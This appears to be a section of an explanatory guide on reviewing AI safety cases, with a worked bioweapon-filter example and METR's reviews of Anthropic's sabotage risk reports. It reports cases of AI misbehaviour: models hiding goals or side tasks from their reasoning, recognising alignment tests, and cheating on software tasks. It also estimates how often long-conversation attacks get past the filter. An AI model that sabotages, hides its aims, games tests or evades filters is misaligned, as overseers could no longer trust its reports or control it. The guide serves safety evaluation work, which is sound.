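8. State which results carry the conclusion and what evidence is still needed. *Source:* synthesis.

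Step 3 has separate questions about removing a result and reversing it because the answers can differ. If a developer reports that a safeguard passed both an easy test and a hard one, a reader could reach the same conclusion without the easy test. But failing the easy test would have been a good reason to stop the release. A result is load-bearing if reversing it would change the conclusion, even when removing it would not.

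### Eight results for one claim

Suppose a developer claims, "For the next six months, people with no more than a basic science degree who use this model through our website will not get enough help from it to make a known biological weapon." The developer accepts that the model has the necessary knowledge, and relies on a filter to block dangerous requests and answers. The model's system card contains eight results.

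| | Result | Mark | Conclusion if removed | Conclusion if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without safeguards, the model beats experts at virology troubleshooting | Context | Same | Same, since the developer could argue inability |
| 2 | The filter blocks 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests | Supporting | Same | Fails |
| 3 | The filter blocks 98% of the same requests after rewording | Supporting | Same | Fails |
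| 4 | In 400 hours, 15 outside experts find no reliable way past the filter | Supporting | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Staff detect 9 of 10 staged weapons projects within two days | Supporting | Fails | Fails |
| 6 | In long conversations, 6% of dangerous requests get a useful answer | Opposing | Looks stronger | Looks stronger |
| 7 | The model gets 94% on a social bias benchmark | Unrelated | Same | Same |
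| 8 | The model fixes 80% of the bugs in a set of programs | Unrelated | Same | Same |

Six of the eight results seem favorable, but two of those six are unrelated to the claim, and two others come from nearly identical tests.

The reviewer next checks the results that matter. Fifteen people shared 400 hours, or about 27 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend much longer. The detection drill had only ten trials, and nine successes are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 56%, using a 95% confidence interval.

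According to a footnote in the card, staff read only the conversations that the filter flags, so results 2 to 5 all depend on the filter. Staff do not see conversations that the filter misses, so the drill is much weaker evidence if the staged projects used plain requests that the filter easily recognises.

The card doesn't cover theft of the model's weights, but the claim is only about the website, so this omission limits the claim rather than refuting it. The card also doesn't confirm that the filter is on for everyone. This is a realistic worry because The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and testing how well the classifiers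 work would not have revealed the gap.

The reviewer also finds that the developer promised in its previous card to delay release if more than 2% of dangerous requests in long conversations got useful answers. The new card omits this limit, and the result is now 6%.

The opposing case starts from that 6%. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of producing a useful answer, an attacker who needs 20 would have to make about 330 attempts on average. A simple program could make those attempts in an afternoon, well before staff respond two days later. The developer could reply that 330 attempts would almost certainly trigger the filter, and that someone with a basic science degree might not be able to tell the useful answers from the wrong ones. Both replies are plausible, but the card gives no evidence for either.

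The conclusion therefore rests on three pieces of evidence: the basic filter test (results 2 and 3 together), the outside attack and the detection drill. They support a narrower claim, that plain requests and fairly short attacks usually fail. To support the original claim, the developer still needs an outside attack that concentrates on long conversations, a larger drill in which the attackers try not to be flagged, and records showing which users the filter covers. It should also explain why it dropped the 2% limit. A third set of reworded requests would add almost no new evidence.

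### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers with access to a company's private information can check more than the system card. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR. Two more METR reviews followed in 2026.

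| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | Main weakness METR found | Change after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk is very low | Agrees | The model might pursue bad aims without writing about them in its reasoning | 23 objections fell to 12 |
| March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees | The model may recognise the alignment tests | METR dropped 8 objections |
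| May 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk from automating research is very low | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate | One staff survey carries most of the case | METR expected to drop 2 objections |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. To check for misrepresentation, METR then tried to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but it interviewed only one before publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

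One of those questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. It had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave cheating out of its reasoning, as in the small training run that Google analysed.

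Anthropic had also cited the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR considered this "barely any evidence", because a model can be easy to trick and still very capable. More generally, METR recommended that Anthropic state which evidence its conclusions depended on.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6, but was uncertain about Anthropic's next claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. The lack of evidence is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden them. Anthropic had considered eight ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and its arguments about three of them relied on the same assessment, so METR had a significant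 objection to all three.

The other main objection concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The risk report said that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Their answers became negative only after Anthropic contacted them again. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, though in its later review it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

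The same survey was the main evidence in the risk report that METR reviewed next. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people could each have thought the chance was 40% and still have produced a unanimous "no". METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In March, METR had reported that all five changed their answers, so a careful outside review had missed the error.

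Without the survey, the published case loses most of its support, because the models had saturated most of Anthropic's other tests of autonomy. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use helps in judging a model after release, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release the model.

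All three reviews agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but in the May review METR said plainly that the company's own evidence didn't establish it. Reporting the reviews as three endorsements would therefore be misleading.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

The objections METR dropped mostly concerned wording, missing explanations and gaps in reasoning. Fixing a report takes much less work than changing a model or its safeguards. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, examines whether companies change their models or safeguards.

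Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard. Of the 179 that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

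The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. Companies may fix problems without announcing the fixes, especially when an announcement would help attackers. They may therefore have acted on some of the 86% of findings that had no documented response, but outsiders usually can't tell. A reviewer who reads in a system card that outside experts tested the model should look for what the experts found and what the developer changed as a result.

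*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a remedy in which the company documents its corrections and its reasons for them. The outside organisation would then retest the system, including for new problems caused by the corrections.

### What different levels of audit can verify

An outside check can range from a week of testing a chatbot to months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to rely on an audit.

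| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can verify | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company, as well as those of one system | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
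| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent checks to catch serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet possible |

In its 2025 review, METR had extensive private information, but it relied on the company's answers and checked them through one interview, so it couldn't have ruled out deception. A reader who has only the system card knows less than an AAL-1 auditor and has to take the developer's word for how it ran the tests.

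An audit can also go out of date in days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to their findings and withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the invented card, one condition would be that the developer hasn't changed the filter. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might benefit from wider auditing, but their admission that the two highest levels are not yet feasible does little to promote it.

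### Language models as reviewers

Manual review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts based on them, and had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

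The models made two main kinds of error. They sometimes invented problems or details, and they often wrote comments too generic to help improve the case. The researchers conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. A review can also be coherent, useful and informative but miss the most serious flaw.

Comments about an assurance case are also hard to grade. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three questions: what the flaw is, where it is, and why it matters.

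One of the better defeaters is that the collider depends entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses, and it specifies which claim this affects. A vaguer one is that the effectiveness of the car's "black box" radar system is uncertain, and it doesn't specify a claim.

The experts often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

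κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the cruise control defeaters, the experts gave the same score for "why" in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Both gave most defeaters a 2, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. Kappa was therefore slightly below zero. The highest kappa on any question was 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the defeaters' scores and got an average F1 of 0.84. They trained it on the defeaters the experts agreed on, which are probably easier to score. A program can also apply a wrong standard consistently. The scores measure whether a defeater is specific and reasonable, so a defeater with a high score may still be false.

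Language models are therefore more useful for listing as many possible defeaters as they can in step 7 than for deciding whether a safety case is good enough. A false alarm takes the reviewer a few minutes to dismiss, while a mistaken approval could let a dangerous model through. If the reviewing model comes from the company under review, or resembles the model being assessed, it may also share the blind spots that the review is supposed to find.

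### Time, access and independence

The Gemini review took six people about four person-months. METR needed about three weeks to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and seven weeks to review one section of the next risk report. Anthropic published its cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so a reviewer who spent three weeks on the first would have finished just as the second came out. Starting with steps 1 to 3 saves time because the reviewer can then skip detailed checks on results that couldn't change the conclusion.

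Access can constrain a review as well as time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Several leading companies have since promised evaluators access to their operations, but access alone proves nothing about safety, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

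Companies usually control reviewers' access, which makes independence difficult. METR conducted both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with an exit clause can keep adverse findings from the public, who would then learn only that a review had taken place. Readers therefore can't use published reviews to estimate how often reviews go badly.

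Reviewers can get better terms, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

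A reviewer who helps to improve a report may become less independent of it. METR's comments led Anthropic to revise its arguments, and METR then judged the revised versions. In 2026, METR dealt with this by publishing its original and updated reviews together, so readers can see what Anthropic's first attempt was like.

### Results that warn of an unexpected risk

The most dangerous mistake in this procedure is to discard a result that seems unrelated to the claim but reveals an unexpected problem. For example, in a test of ability that measured how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different testing software and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. Even so, the cheating was one of several kinds of misbehaviour that made METR doubt whether Anthropic's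 alignment assessment had caught everything.

A flaw in one test can also affect how much a reviewer trusts the others. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on the model's ability to hide suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the reported score implied. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

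Reviewers should set unrelated results aside without deleting them, so that they can go through them again before finishing and look for anything surprising. If the previous model in the invented example fixed only 30% of the bugs, the jump to 80% would be a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the new model's ability to find ways around the filter.
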